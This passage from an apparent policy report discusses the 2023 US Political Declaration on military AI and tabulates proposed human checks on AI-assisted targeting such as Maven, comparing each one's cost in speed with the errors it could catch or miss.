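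In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which isn't legally binding. It also calls on states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. Staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence needed that kind of training. The training is most useful if it covers a particular system, because an officer can't learn what Maven checks from a general warning about bias.

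The table compares the proposals by what they would cost in speed and which errors they could catch.

| Proposal | Cost in speed | Errors it could catch | Errors it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second source for each target (U.S. House of Representatives) | Minutes per target | Machine labels that other evidence contradicts | Mistakes that both sources share |
| Limits set before a mission (Small Wars Journal) | Planning time, but none during the attack | A badly chosen area, target type or confidence threshold | Changes after launch |
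| Certified software (ARI) | Probably weeks or months before a contract, and more after major updates | Models that fail in unfamiliar places or at untested jobs | Out-of-date target files |
| Certified staff and a checklist (Deveraux) | Time in class, then minutes per mission | Misused equipment and skipped precautions | False information that looks sound |
| Shared accident reports (Deveraux) | None before a strike | Repeats of a known mistake | The first mistake of its kind |
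| Training under the Political Declaration | Time in class | Misplaced trust in the software | False information that looks sound |

Most of this burden would fall in peacetime. Only the second-source check would add time to every target. Staff could do much of that check for fixed buildings before a war and repeat it shortly before a strike. For targets that appear during the fighting, the check would slow a process that commanders want the software to speed up.
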